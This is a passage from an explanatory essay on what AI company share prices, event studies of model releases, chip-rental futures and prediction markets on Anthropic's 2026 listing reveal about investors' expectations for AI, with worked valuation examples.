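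Suppose Nvidia keeps earning $261 billion a year for five years, and its profits then settle at a new level from which they grow 3% a year. Suppose also that all the profit goes to shareholders, who discount it at 10%. The first five years' profits are worth about $990 billion today. For the company to be worth $2.8 trillion, later profits must be worth $1.8 trillion today, or $2.9 trillion in five years. Multiplying this by *r* − *g* (10% − 3% = 7%) gives the profit required in the sixth year, about $200 billion. The same calculation for the October peak gives about $490 billion.

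So the October price made sense if profits would nearly double and stay there, while the November price made sense even if they fell by about a fifth. Both figures depend heavily on the discount rate. To justify the November price, profits would have to be $130 billion at a discount rate of 8% and $295 billion at 12%.

Interest rates can't explain the fall itself, though. If investors had still expected the profits that the October price required, their discount rate would have had to rise from 10% to more than 15% in six weeks to bring the value down to $2.8 trillion. Government bond yields didn't rise nearly that much, so the cause was lower expected profits, a higher risk premium, or both.

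Counting all profit as money for shareholders is a generous assumption. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion that quarter, or 43% of what it earned, on dividends and buying back its own shares. Shareholders still own the rest, but its value may depend on the same AI boom. For example, Nvidia was one of seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment in biggest IPO ever* (Nolan, 2026).

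Profit also depends on how much of its revenue Nvidia can keep, which was 56 cents of every dollar in the October quarter. At that margin, a profit of $490 billion requires revenue of about $860 billion a year, compared with a current rate of $463 billion. If competition halved the margin, the same profit would require $1.7 trillion. An investor could therefore expect customers to triple their spending on Nvidia's chips and still think the October price too high, if they also expected competition to halve the margin.

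### The case against reading AI timelines from shares

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that share prices can't usefully be used to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. One reason they give is that shares would become worthless if AI killed everyone. Growing fear of this would lower the share prices of AI companies, even if investors thought the technology was advancing very fast.

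Shareholders might not get the profits even if AI goes well. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, other developers could make similar promises, and a government might nationalise a company that built very powerful AI. Competition could also force developers to pass the gains on to customers.

The most advanced developers may also not be publicly traded. When Chow and colleagues wrote in January 2023, no share index would have directly shown investors' belief that OpenAI would build transformative AI within a year, even if they had been certain of it. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 partly answers this objection, but only for share prices since then.

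Their last objection concerns the discount rate, and the Ramsey rule makes it precise. Suppose that companies' payments grow at the same rate as consumption, and leave risk aside. Since *r* = ρ + γ*g*, the gap in the share formula becomes

*r* − *g* = ρ + (γ − 1)*g*

If γ is 1, growth drops out and share prices don't respond to it at all, relative to current payments. If γ is 2 and ρ is 3%, a rise in growth from 1% to 3% widens the gap from 4% to 6%, and prices fall by a third. If γ is 0.5, the gap narrows from 2.5% to 1.5%, and prices rise by two thirds. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane for the view that the evidence favours the case in which faster growth lowers share prices. (Their post states the condition for this the wrong way round. On this formula prices fall when γ is above 1, so when its inverse, σ, is below 1.)

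One commenter on the post suggested comparing AI shares with other shares to remove the effect of changes in the discount rate. This only partly works, because a higher discount rate lowers share prices more for companies whose profits lie further ahead. If *r* rises from 8% to 9%, an AI share with expected growth of 6% loses 33% of its value, while another share with expected growth of 2% loses 14%. The AI share would fall by 22% relative to the other without any news about AI.

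Another reply is that people who ignored the warning made a lot of money. A second commenter put Nvidia's value at $400 billion at the time. By October 2026 the company was worth about thirteen times that, and even after the autumn fall it was worth seven times that. Those who expected fast progress and bought chip shares were right about where some of the profits would go.

But their success is poor evidence that share prices forecast AI. Nvidia could rise so far only because its price in early 2023 had not reflected what was coming. An investor who expected companies to spend heavily on AI but thought transformative AI impossible would have made the same profit. The second commenter argued that nobody knows what Nvidia would have been worth without any prospect of advanced AI, so nobody could tell how much of the $400 billion was a bet on it.

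### Shares as insurance against being replaced

In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), people buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their own livelihoods to AI, so a high share price need not mean that investors expect high profits. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents produced most of the paper from them.

In the model, each year has a small chance of a "singularity", meaning a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves because the gains go to owners of private AI companies in which the household can't invest. The household therefore consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much to it. In the same event, listed AI companies' share of all company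 payments jumps from 15% to 32%. Because the economy is also 50% larger, their payments more than triple, while those of other companies rise by only 20%.

The table gives share prices in the model as multiples of yearly payments.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
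| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares per dollar of current dividends. Higher expected dividends explain only a little of this gap. If a dollar were worth no more to the household after the singularity than at any other time, the same equations and expected dividends would give price-to-dividend ratios of about 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for other shares. The rest of the gap is what people pay for the insurance AI shares provide against the singularity. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap because nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

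This affects calculations of required profits like the one in the Nvidia example. An investor who buys AI shares for protection may accept a return well below 10%, just as someone who insures a house doesn't expect to make money on the policy. The profits needed to justify the price would then be lower.

How much of the actual price of AI shares is insurance is another matter. Chen chose the numbers for illustration, and the comparison with real markets is loose. The Nasdaq index rose about 50% more than the S&P 500 after 2015, which fits the model, but growth in earnings accounts for part of that. The mechanism also needs people who fear for their jobs to buy AI shares in large amounts. In Caleb Maresca's explanation of falling bond yields, the people with most to lose own few shares and put their savings into safe bonds instead. If most workers behave like that, little of the insurance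 premium would show up in share prices. (Chen warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but it concerns whether households would want to block AI development and doesn't affect the prices.)

### ChatGPT and the firms that could use it

An event study measures how a share's price moves around a piece of news, so researchers can learn from the price without deciding what the share ought to be worth. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market falls 1%, the expected change is −1.5%. If the share falls 4%, the remaining −2.5% is its abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to the news.

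Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To find out which firms' workers it could help or replace, they used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge 19,265 task descriptions from a database of occupations. For each task, theCriterion was whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They combined the results into an exposure score for each occupation. They then used public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to work out which occupations each listed firm employs, and sorted the firms into five groups by exposure.

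In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed fifth of firms returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed fifth. The gap was about the same when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared firms only with others in the same industry, so it didn't come only from technology companies outperforming mining companies. In a revised version of the paper, they put the total gain at 5% and report that it was larger at firms with more data of their own. Those firms' later hiring and profits suggest that investors expected AI to replace some of their workers.

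Some exposed firms did not gain, and in property and leasing, the more exposed firms did worse than the less exposed ones. This may be because new competitors benefit most where AI reduces the advantage an established firm gets from its staff.

The study gives a clear example of value capture outside the AI industry. Investors expected many firms that would only use ChatGPT to keep some of the savings rather than pass them all on to customers through lower prices. But the result depends on one date, and anything else that favoured office work over manual work in those two weeks would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The timing is also puzzling, because the gap kept growing for weeks and passed 9% by the end of March 2023, whereas prices that reflect all available information should have jumped at once. Either investors took months to work out what ChatGPT meant, or they were responding to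 the AI news that followed it.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek said training the underlying model cost $5.6 million. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

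Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. The loss of about $589 billion was the largest any company had suffered in a day, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gave the common explanation that if developers could build a leading model so cheaply, it was unclear how many of Nvidia's best chips they needed.

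There were good reasons to doubt this. DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of earlier research and trial runs, and analysts later questioned it. Cheaper AI can also increase total spending on chips. If the computing needed for each task falls by 90% and customers ask for twenty times as many tasks, total computing doubles. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

The timing of the fall is another difficulty, because it came a week after R1's release and a month after DeepSeek published the training cost on 27 December. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, thinks investors reacted only once they had seen how many people were using the model and what outside experts thought of it. That is plausible, but it means an event study with a short window around the release would have found almost no reaction.

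Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers, rose from 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Anyone who sold Nvidia because they expected the world to need fewer chips was wrong, but the 17% fall in its price may still have been reasonable at the time. A fall of about that size makes sense if investors thought there was a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's value.

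In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released a model close to the best American ones, Kimi K3. Taboga compares the two episodes.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
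| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by the same amount each time, but different companies took the losses. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so investors had no new reason to expect lower spending on chips. They had learned instead that one more company could sell models of this quality. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sell similar models and little else, fell the most. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent hardly moved. Both also develop models, but they can earn money from those models through their cloud services, shops and hundreds of millions of customers.

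Taboga concludes that freely available models shift profits within the AI industry more than they destroy them. Customers of large developers pay for a service that includes computing capacity, software tools and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it couldn't serve them all. Still, the big American developers' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though use of their closed models grew almost fortyfold. An accurate forecast of usage could therefore have been badly wrong about which companies would get the business.

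None of the percentages in the table is an abnormal return. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 the war between America and Iran flared up again while chip makers' shares were already falling. Taboga doesn't try to separate these influences from the models' effect, and says that effect may even have been larger than the falls, since good news may have offset some of it.

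### Evidence from many model releases

Averaging over many releases should cancel out some of this noise. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 380 trillion tokens. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of AI use, and defined each firm's exposure as how closely its shares moved with that measure. Around releases from the leading developers, shares in the most exposed firms outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Releases from other developers had smaller effects.

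The exposed firms returned 0.60% a week more than the least exposed firms over the whole period, and still 0.34% a week more when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with important releases. So more than half of the advantage had no direct connection with new models, and an event study would not capture that part.

This fits poorly with Chen's account, because people accept a poor average return on insurance, so AI shares should earn less than other shares if they are mainly insurance. But insurance pays out when the insured event happens. If AI advanced faster in these two years than investors had expected, exposed shares would have done well whatever people's reasons for buying them. OpenRouter is also a narrow source, because it handles only about 2% of the world's token use and an unusually large proportion of its users are software developers.

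*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares the releases of 23 open models, which anyone could download, with those of 24 closed models. Shares in American technology companies seemed to do worse around the open releases, as they did after DeepSeek's, but Björkegren considers the results too noisy to rely on. The difference between open and closed models was clearer in bond yields.

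A smaller study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), looked at share prices around several news events about AI agents in early 2026. Around the 24 February event, prices fell most sharply at service companies whose revenue was at risk if AI sped up the work they sell. Trading in those companies' shares roughly doubled, but it also doubled in the comparison companies, which suggests that other news was moving the market on the same days. The study presents the result as exploratory.

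These studies show that investors distinguish between companies that AI helps and companies that it threatens. This is much better evidence of who investors think will keep the profits than of how capable they think AI will become, because one group's gains and the other's losses can both grow while the overall market stays flat.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, was up as much as 18.7% for the year. By the close on 20 November it was down more than 2% for the year, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*.

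The fall began among companies that build data centres or rent out the chips in them. In early October several of these companies, including the Australian chip-rental company Firmus Grid and the data-centre operator AirTrunk, delayed or withdrew plans to list on the stock market. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* describes how investors moved their money into chip makers, which seemed safer, and then into very large companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, until those fell as well.

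There was more bad news in November. In the midterm elections, voters backed moratoriums on new data centres and chose governors who might slow construction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs with a customer and with an executive who worked under him, but he had returned by 24 November. On 17 November Nvidia announced that its revenue had doubled in a year and forecast a further rise, yet its shares ended the week down 22.7%. Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $115.10 on their first day of trading, 19 November, and closed below $90 the next day.

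The Nasdaq fell 5.3% on 20 November alone. News came out that day that American regulators were examining Nvidia's accounts, and International Business Times' *From Nvidia To Amazon, Tech Giants Face Stunning Reversal* (2026) also mentions growing expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again. Nvidia was now worth roughly what it had been after the DeepSeek shock, although its revenue had more than doubled since then.

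Brad Conger, the chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that no single event was to blame. He thought investors had expected too much and came to see that the spending on AI would require "heroic assumptions" about future revenue. Conger traced their doubts to June, when the price of tokens fell considerably, which suggested that customers would not buy unlimited amounts at any price.

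Token prices are hard to interpret for the same reason as the price of tin. They fall if customers want less, but also if developers find cheaper ways to run their models or undercut one another. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's state pension fund, thinks demand was still strong, because rents were rising even for old AI chips. O'Brien and Conger could both be right. If developers pay more for chips and charge less for tokens, their profits suffer no matter how much AI their customers use.

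The fall began about a month before the elections and before the scandal at Nvidia, so neither can have caused it to start, although investors may have anticipated the election results. The scandal also can't be the only reason for Nvidia's losses, since other AI companies' shares fell heavily too. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12% on 20 November and closed below its March 2025 listing price. Higher interest rates probably weren't the main cause of that day's fall, because long-term bond yields went down and shares in healthcare and household goods rose.

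That still leaves the withdrawn listings, token prices, doubts about spending, tighter credit, the elections, the scandal, the accounting inquiry and possible new limits on chip exports. With eight possible causes and only one fall, there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Some may also be effects of the fall, since companies withdraw listings when they think investors have lost interest, and lenders tighten credit when share prices drop. The episode shows that investors can change their minds about AI companies very quickly, but not which news changed them or whether the October or November prices were more accurate.

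The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on the last day of this fall in AI shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. The mathematician Levent Alpöge says the first of the advances that led to it came on 6 October, the day the Nasdaq peaked, so this major AI achievement developed over almost exactly the six weeks in which AI shares collapsed.

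Share prices did not visibly react to the news. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% that day, but it was the company's first full day of trading, after a steep rise the day before, and the whole market was falling. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, reached 38.5 that week. That corresponds to typical daily changes of about 2.4%, so a 1% rise caused by the proof would have been impossible to see.

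It's unclear whether the shares should have risen. Few customers will pay for proofs in number theory, so the direct effect on Anthropic's revenue is small. The indirect effect could be much larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including developing better AI. An investor who believed this might have bought Anthropic's shares hoping for enormous profits, or sold them because the profits would be worthless if Yudkowsky is also right about the danger.

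## Futures on computing power and on AI company values

The price of renting an AI chip depends on fewer things than an AI company's share price, mainly the supply of computing power and the demand for it. In 2026 several exchanges tried to create futures markets for chip rental prices, and others let people trade on what Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth once they went public.

### How a chip-rental future works

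In a futures contract, a buyer and a seller agree today on a price for something at a later date. AI companies often rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run their models, so a chip-rental future is priced in dollars per GPU-hour. The exchange operator CME designed two such contracts, one for Nvidia's H100 and one for the newer B200. Each represents a month's rent for one chip, according to Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute*.

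When a futures contract on computing power ends, the exchange compares the agreed price with a published index of chip rents, and one side pays the other the difference in cash. Suppose a startup expects to rent 1,000 H100s next June and buys 1,000 June contracts at $2.50 an hour. Each contract covers one H100 for a month, or about 730 hours. If the contracts settle at $3, the startup receives 730 × $0.50 = $365 per contract, or $365,000 in total, which offsets the higher rent. If they settle at $2, the startup loses $365,000 on the contracts but saves the same amount on rent. A company that owns chips can sell the same contracts to protect itself against falling rents.

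CME's index comes from a small company called Silicon Data. 杨 describes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* how the company collects prices every day from cloud companies, data-centre operators and private rental markets. It converts them into a standard hourly rent because the same chip costs different amounts in different regions and under different terms. If the startup's supplier raises its rent to $3.40 while the index reaches only $3, the contracts cover just over half of the increase.

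The prices of contracts for successive dates form a forward curve. The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power* explains that the prediction market Kalshi uses an algorithm to join weekly and monthly event contracts into a single curve reaching up to a year ahead. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in early August, a Kalshi contract that would pay $1 if the H200 chip's average rent for the month exceeded $5 cost 30 cents. Suppose similar contracts for $4 and $6 had cost 80 cents and 5 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices imply a 20% chance of a rent below $4, 50% of $4 to $5, 25% of $5 to $6 and 5% of anything higher. Taking $3.50, $4.50, $5.50 and $6.50 as typical rents for the four ranges gives an expected rent of $4.65, which is one point on the curve.

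The price of an oil future can't rise far above today's oil price, because traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it for future delivery. Computing time can't be stored, since an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. Chip-rental futures curves can therefore slope steeply up or down, and in principle they reflect expectations more directly than oil or gold curves do. They can still contain a risk premium. If chip owners are more eager than their customers to lock in rents, they will accept less than the rent they expect, and the curve will slope down even if everyone expects rents to hold steady.

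### Which contracts people can trade

CME's futures had not started trading by November 2026. CME had planned to launch them on 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, extended its review twice. On 4 November, CME agreed to the second extension, of at least 60 days, so trading can start in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). In return, CME asked that no other regulated exchange list similar contracts in the meantime. Its rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) had announced futures based on an index from the startup Ornn but had given no launch date by September, according to 정's *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (2026).

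Kalshi didn't have to wait, because it could list yes-or-no event contracts on chip rental prices through its existing exchange. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected in August to the long review CME faced when Kalshi already offered something similar.

Trading in Kalshi's chip contracts was tiny, though, compared with the more than $70 billion of oil futures traded every day. Roberts quotes the research firm Allium, which counted $4.4 million of trading in the chip contracts up to 27 July and $285,000 on Kalshi's rival Polymarket. Traders on Kalshi then held about 517,000 open contracts, which could pay out at most $517,000.

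| Exchange | What it offers | Rent index | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Event contracts on five chips, and a forward curve | Ornn | Trading; $4.4 million by 27 July |
| Polymarket | Event contracts on three chips | Silicon Data | Trading; $285,000 by 27 July |
| Polymarket US | Event contracts on chip rents and token prices | Ornn | Filed in August for listing from 24 August |
| CME | H100 and B200 futures | Silicon Data | Under review until at least early 2027 |
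| ICE | Chip-rental futures | Ornn | Announced, no date by September |
| MNX | Futures on company values and AI test scores, among others | Not needed for these | Trading with real money |

Polymarket US, Polymarket's exchange for American customers, has filed contracts on AI computing power. One is a bet on whether Ornn's H100 index will be at least $2.50 an hour on 15 March 2027. In *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*, Breen thought it uncertain whether the exchange would launch the contracts while the regulator was still consulting.

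MNX, a cryptocurrency-based exchange from two people at the forecasting site Manifold, was also small. In mid-November, Manifold's users gave it a 20% chance of reaching $100 million in trading during 2026, according to a market listed alongside Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*.

### What worried the regulator

The CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, called computing power "essentially a digital oil" and wanted America to set the benchmark price. But in August the agency asked for comments on whether that price would be reliable. Companies negotiate most rents privately, and a few suppliers may be large enough to influence an index. Breen reports that the CFTC asked whether it should allow a contract to settle on data it "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil". It also asked how an exchange would stop a supplier from moving the index by changing its advertised rents, shifting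 chips into or out of a particular marketplace, or choosing whether to trade just before settlement.

A hypothetical example shows why a firm might be tempted to manipulate the index. Suppose a firm holds 100,000 contracts of 730 hours each, so it gains $7.3 million if the index rises by 10 cents an hour. If it can cause that rise by renting 2,000 chips for a week at 50 cents an hour above the market rate, it pays only $168,000 in extra rent. The manipulation is profitable because the futures market in this example is much larger than the rental market behind the index.

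More than 100 responses had arrived by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). Andrawes Bahou, who runs the startup Compute Desk, warned that indexes based on short-term rentals were likely to attract manipulation because moving prices in such a thin market costs little. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, said related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

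Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, disagreed. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes him as saying that Silicon Data's indexes are robust and hard to manipulate, and that the long consultation was a mistake. Wilson isn't neutral, because DRW part-owns Silicon Data and plans to trade the new futures, and he co-founded Compute Exchange, a marketplace that supplies some of the index's data. CME's investment arm and Jump, another trading firm with plans for the contracts, have also invested in Silicon Data. These ties don't show that anything is wrong with the index, but they make the CFTC's questions about who can check the data more pressing.

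### What a falling curve can mean

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour today, while a futures contract for a year from now costs $1.50. One possible reason is that companies are opening data centres faster than demand is growing. AI developers would then get more computing for their money and could train larger models.

Better chips would have the same effect. If a new chip does three times as much work per hour as an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1.50 an hour for the H100. More efficient software can also lower rents, unless it raises total demand for chips (the Jevons paradox).

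The curve may also fall because traders expect customers to be disappointed with AI and use less of it, which would be bad news about adoption and perhaps about capability. The $1.50 price alone can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing the futures curves for different chips helps a little in explaining a fall in prices. If the H100's curve falls and the B200's doesn't, it is probably because newer chips are displacing older ones. If both fall, the cause could be new supply or weak demand. Telling these apart requires data on how many hours customers rent, which futures prices don't include.

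A rising curve is no easier to interpret. In spring 2026, Semafor reported, the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had doubled since February, and the rent for H100s had risen 63% in a month. Fast-growing demand for AI was pushing prices up, but so was a shortage of memory chips. Anyone who took the higher rents as a sign of faster AI progress would have mistaken some of the shortage's effect for progress.

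The largest buyers make all this harder because they get most of their computing through long contracts rather than the hourly market. Ornn and Silicon Data can't see the privately agreed prices in those contracts. Semafor reports that both rely on data from smaller cloud companies, whose prices tend to be more volatile. Anthropic alone had committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to Polymarket's summary of its filing in *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*.

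Long contracts can make hourly rents exaggerate changes in demand. If customers have reserved 90% of all chips for years ahead, only 10% are left to rent by the hour. Extra demand for 2% of all chips would then equal a fifth of the hourly market, and rents could jump. Rents could also collapse if demand fell by the same amount, even while the leading developers kept training models at prices they had agreed long before.

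The big buyers may also have little reason to trade these futures. Wilson has said that companies like Meta and Google benefit from opaque prices. If those companies stayed out, a futures price would mostly reflect the expectations of smaller cloud companies, startups and speculators.

### Early curves and later rents

There is little evidence on accuracy because the oldest curves date from 2026. Before that there were only informal expectations, and they were poor. Wayne Nelms, who co-founded Ornn in 2025, recalls that everyone asked why the cost of computing would ever go up. The cost was rising steeply within about a year.

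Kalshi's first curves, from July 2026, suggested that rents would stay fairly constant over the next year. Paul O'Brien thought rents were still rising in the autumn. If he was right, the curves were too low for their first few months, but he gave no figures. The end of the curves can't be checked before July 2027.

Allium measured accuracy over very short horizons. Two days before a Kalshi chip contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from where it ended up. That is poor for a contract that settles on a monthly average, because most of the average is already known by then. By 29 August, traders know nearly all of August's rents, and rents in the last two days would have to be about two and a half times the earlier level to raise the average by 10%. Sudden news can rarely explain gaps that large, but too little trading probably can. Allium concluded that the contracts weren't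 ready for serious hedging.

### Perpetual futures on companies without a share price

An ordinary future's price has to match the value of what it tracks on the contract's last day. A perpetual future has no last day, so regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to a reference price. If a perpetual on a company trades at $1,020 billion while the reference is $1,000 billion, buyers pay sellers a small percentage every few hours. This encourages traders to sell the contract rather than hold it, which pushes its price down. If it trades below the reference, sellers pay buyers.

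For a listed company, the reference is the market value of its shares. An unlisted company has no market value, so the exchange must use something like the valuation from the last funding round or the contract's own recent prices. Outsiders also can't easily buy the real shares when the contract is too expensive or sell them when it is too cheap. The contract's price therefore depends heavily on the few people who trade it, at least until the company lists and the contract can be settled against its market value.

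The exchange Ventuals offered a perpetual future on Anthropic that would settle when the company went public. In early 2026 it implied a value of about $550 billion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the implied value fell to $475 billion when the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but returned to $550 billion within a day or two. The blog explained the recovery by saying that the designation would affect only a small part of Anthropic's business, that the courts might overturn it, and that the dispute had brought the company a lot of favourable publicity.

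On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% after the news, then recovered to 83%. Because the rebound made up only half the loss, Astral Codex Ten went slightly too far in taking it to mean that the news had no effect. Traders were still right that the designation would not ruin the company, which raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May.

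### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price of $83 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company's value at that price depends on which shares are counted. The basic count covers existing shares, and the fully diluted count adds those that employees and others can obtain later, for example through stock options.

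In *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, Duprey (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $83 a share at about $1.1 trillion using the basic share count and $1.5 trillion using the fully diluted count. These figures imply roughly 13.3 billion and 18 billion shares.

| Share price | Value, basic count | Value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (sale) | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
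| $111.50 (opening) | $1.48 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $97 (close) | $1.29 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

News reports used both share counts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion in the morning, which fits the fully diluted count. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the basic count. A reader who saw both would have thought Anthropic had lost over a third of its value in a few hours, but the share price had dropped 13%.

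The forecasts look very different depending on the count. Polymarket offered a set of ranges, so the table uses the average of their midpoints, weighted by the odds in early November.

| Forecast | Implied value | Error, basic count | Error, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventuals, early 2026 | $550 billion | −57% | −69% |
| Polymarket, early November | $1,690 billion | +31% | −4% |
| MNX, 18 November | $1,739 billion | +35% | −1% |

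Polymarket's contract used the basic share count, so the winning range was $1.25 to $1.5 trillion. In early November traders had given that range a 6.5% chance and the range above it 65.5%. This was a bad forecast on the contract's terms. But the traders expected a share price of about $94, close to the actual $97, if they were thinking of the fully diluted value, or about $127 if they were using the basic count.

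The movement in the odds suggests that many traders were using the wrong share count. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78 and then raised the price to $83, which should have made a high valuation more likely. Yet the odds of a close above $1.5 trillion fell from 90% a month before the listing to 28% on the morning itself, and the odds on the range that proved correct rose from 40% to 62% over the last day. Duprey also attributes the gap to the share count. This mistake probably explains most of Polymarket's error, though AI shares also fell during those weeks, which would have lowered the odds anyway.

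The early odds also had very little money behind them. By early November, traders had exchanged $319,365 across all the ranges, and only $19,467 of that was on the range that won. Anyone who read the rules carefully would have profited from correcting the mistake.

MNX's price of $1,739 billion is harder to judge because the contract's description on Manifold doesn't specify which share count to use. The contract refers to Anthropic's "market capitalization after IPO", which normally means the basic count. On that count, the price implied $131 a share, 68% above the top of the range Anthropic had offered. On the fully diluted count, it implied $96, which is much more believable as a forecast. The diluted count is about 36% larger than the basic one, which is almost exactly the size of MNX's error. But if the contract settled on the basic count, anyone who bought at that price lost about a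 quarter of what they paid.

Some people noticed the problem at the time. Manifold ran a play-money perpetual that used MNX's price as its reference, and on 18 November sellers of the perpetual were paying buyers 0.022% an hour, or about half a percent a day. Such payments normally mean that traders are betting on a lower price than the reference. One trader wrote that nothing in the criteria justified such a high price.

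The Ventuals forecast was far too low whichever way the shares are counted. About a quarter of the difference between $550 billion and $1.29 trillion is money that investors paid in later. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and Anthropic (2026) reported receiving $91.6 billion from the public sale. With the $26 billion from Nvidia and the other partners, that comes to about $183 billion.

Most of the rest probably reflects growth that traders hadn't expected. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Ventuals traders also had to forecast most of a year ahead. MNX's traders, if they did come within 1%, had a much easier task because it was a day before the listing and they already knew the price range in which Anthropic was offering its shares.

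OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which will allow another test. MNX's contract on its value stood at $1,506 billion in mid-November.

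## How prediction markets price AI questions

People used Polymarket to bet on Anthropic's value and on when it would go public. They could buy a separate event contract for each of a dozen deadlines between 15 November and 31 December 2026, and by early November they had traded $6.5 million of these contracts.

### From wording to payout

At that point Polymarket showed a 23% chance that Anthropic would list by 19 November. A Yes contract for that date cost 24 cents and a No contract cost 78 cents, and the correct one would pay $1. Both prices came from an order book, a list of the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell. A Yes and a No together always pay $1, so offering to sell No at 78 cents is the same as offering to buy Yes at 22 cents. The 23% was the midpoint between 22 and 24 cents. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so a buyer who paid 24 cents should have made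 a 76-cent profit.

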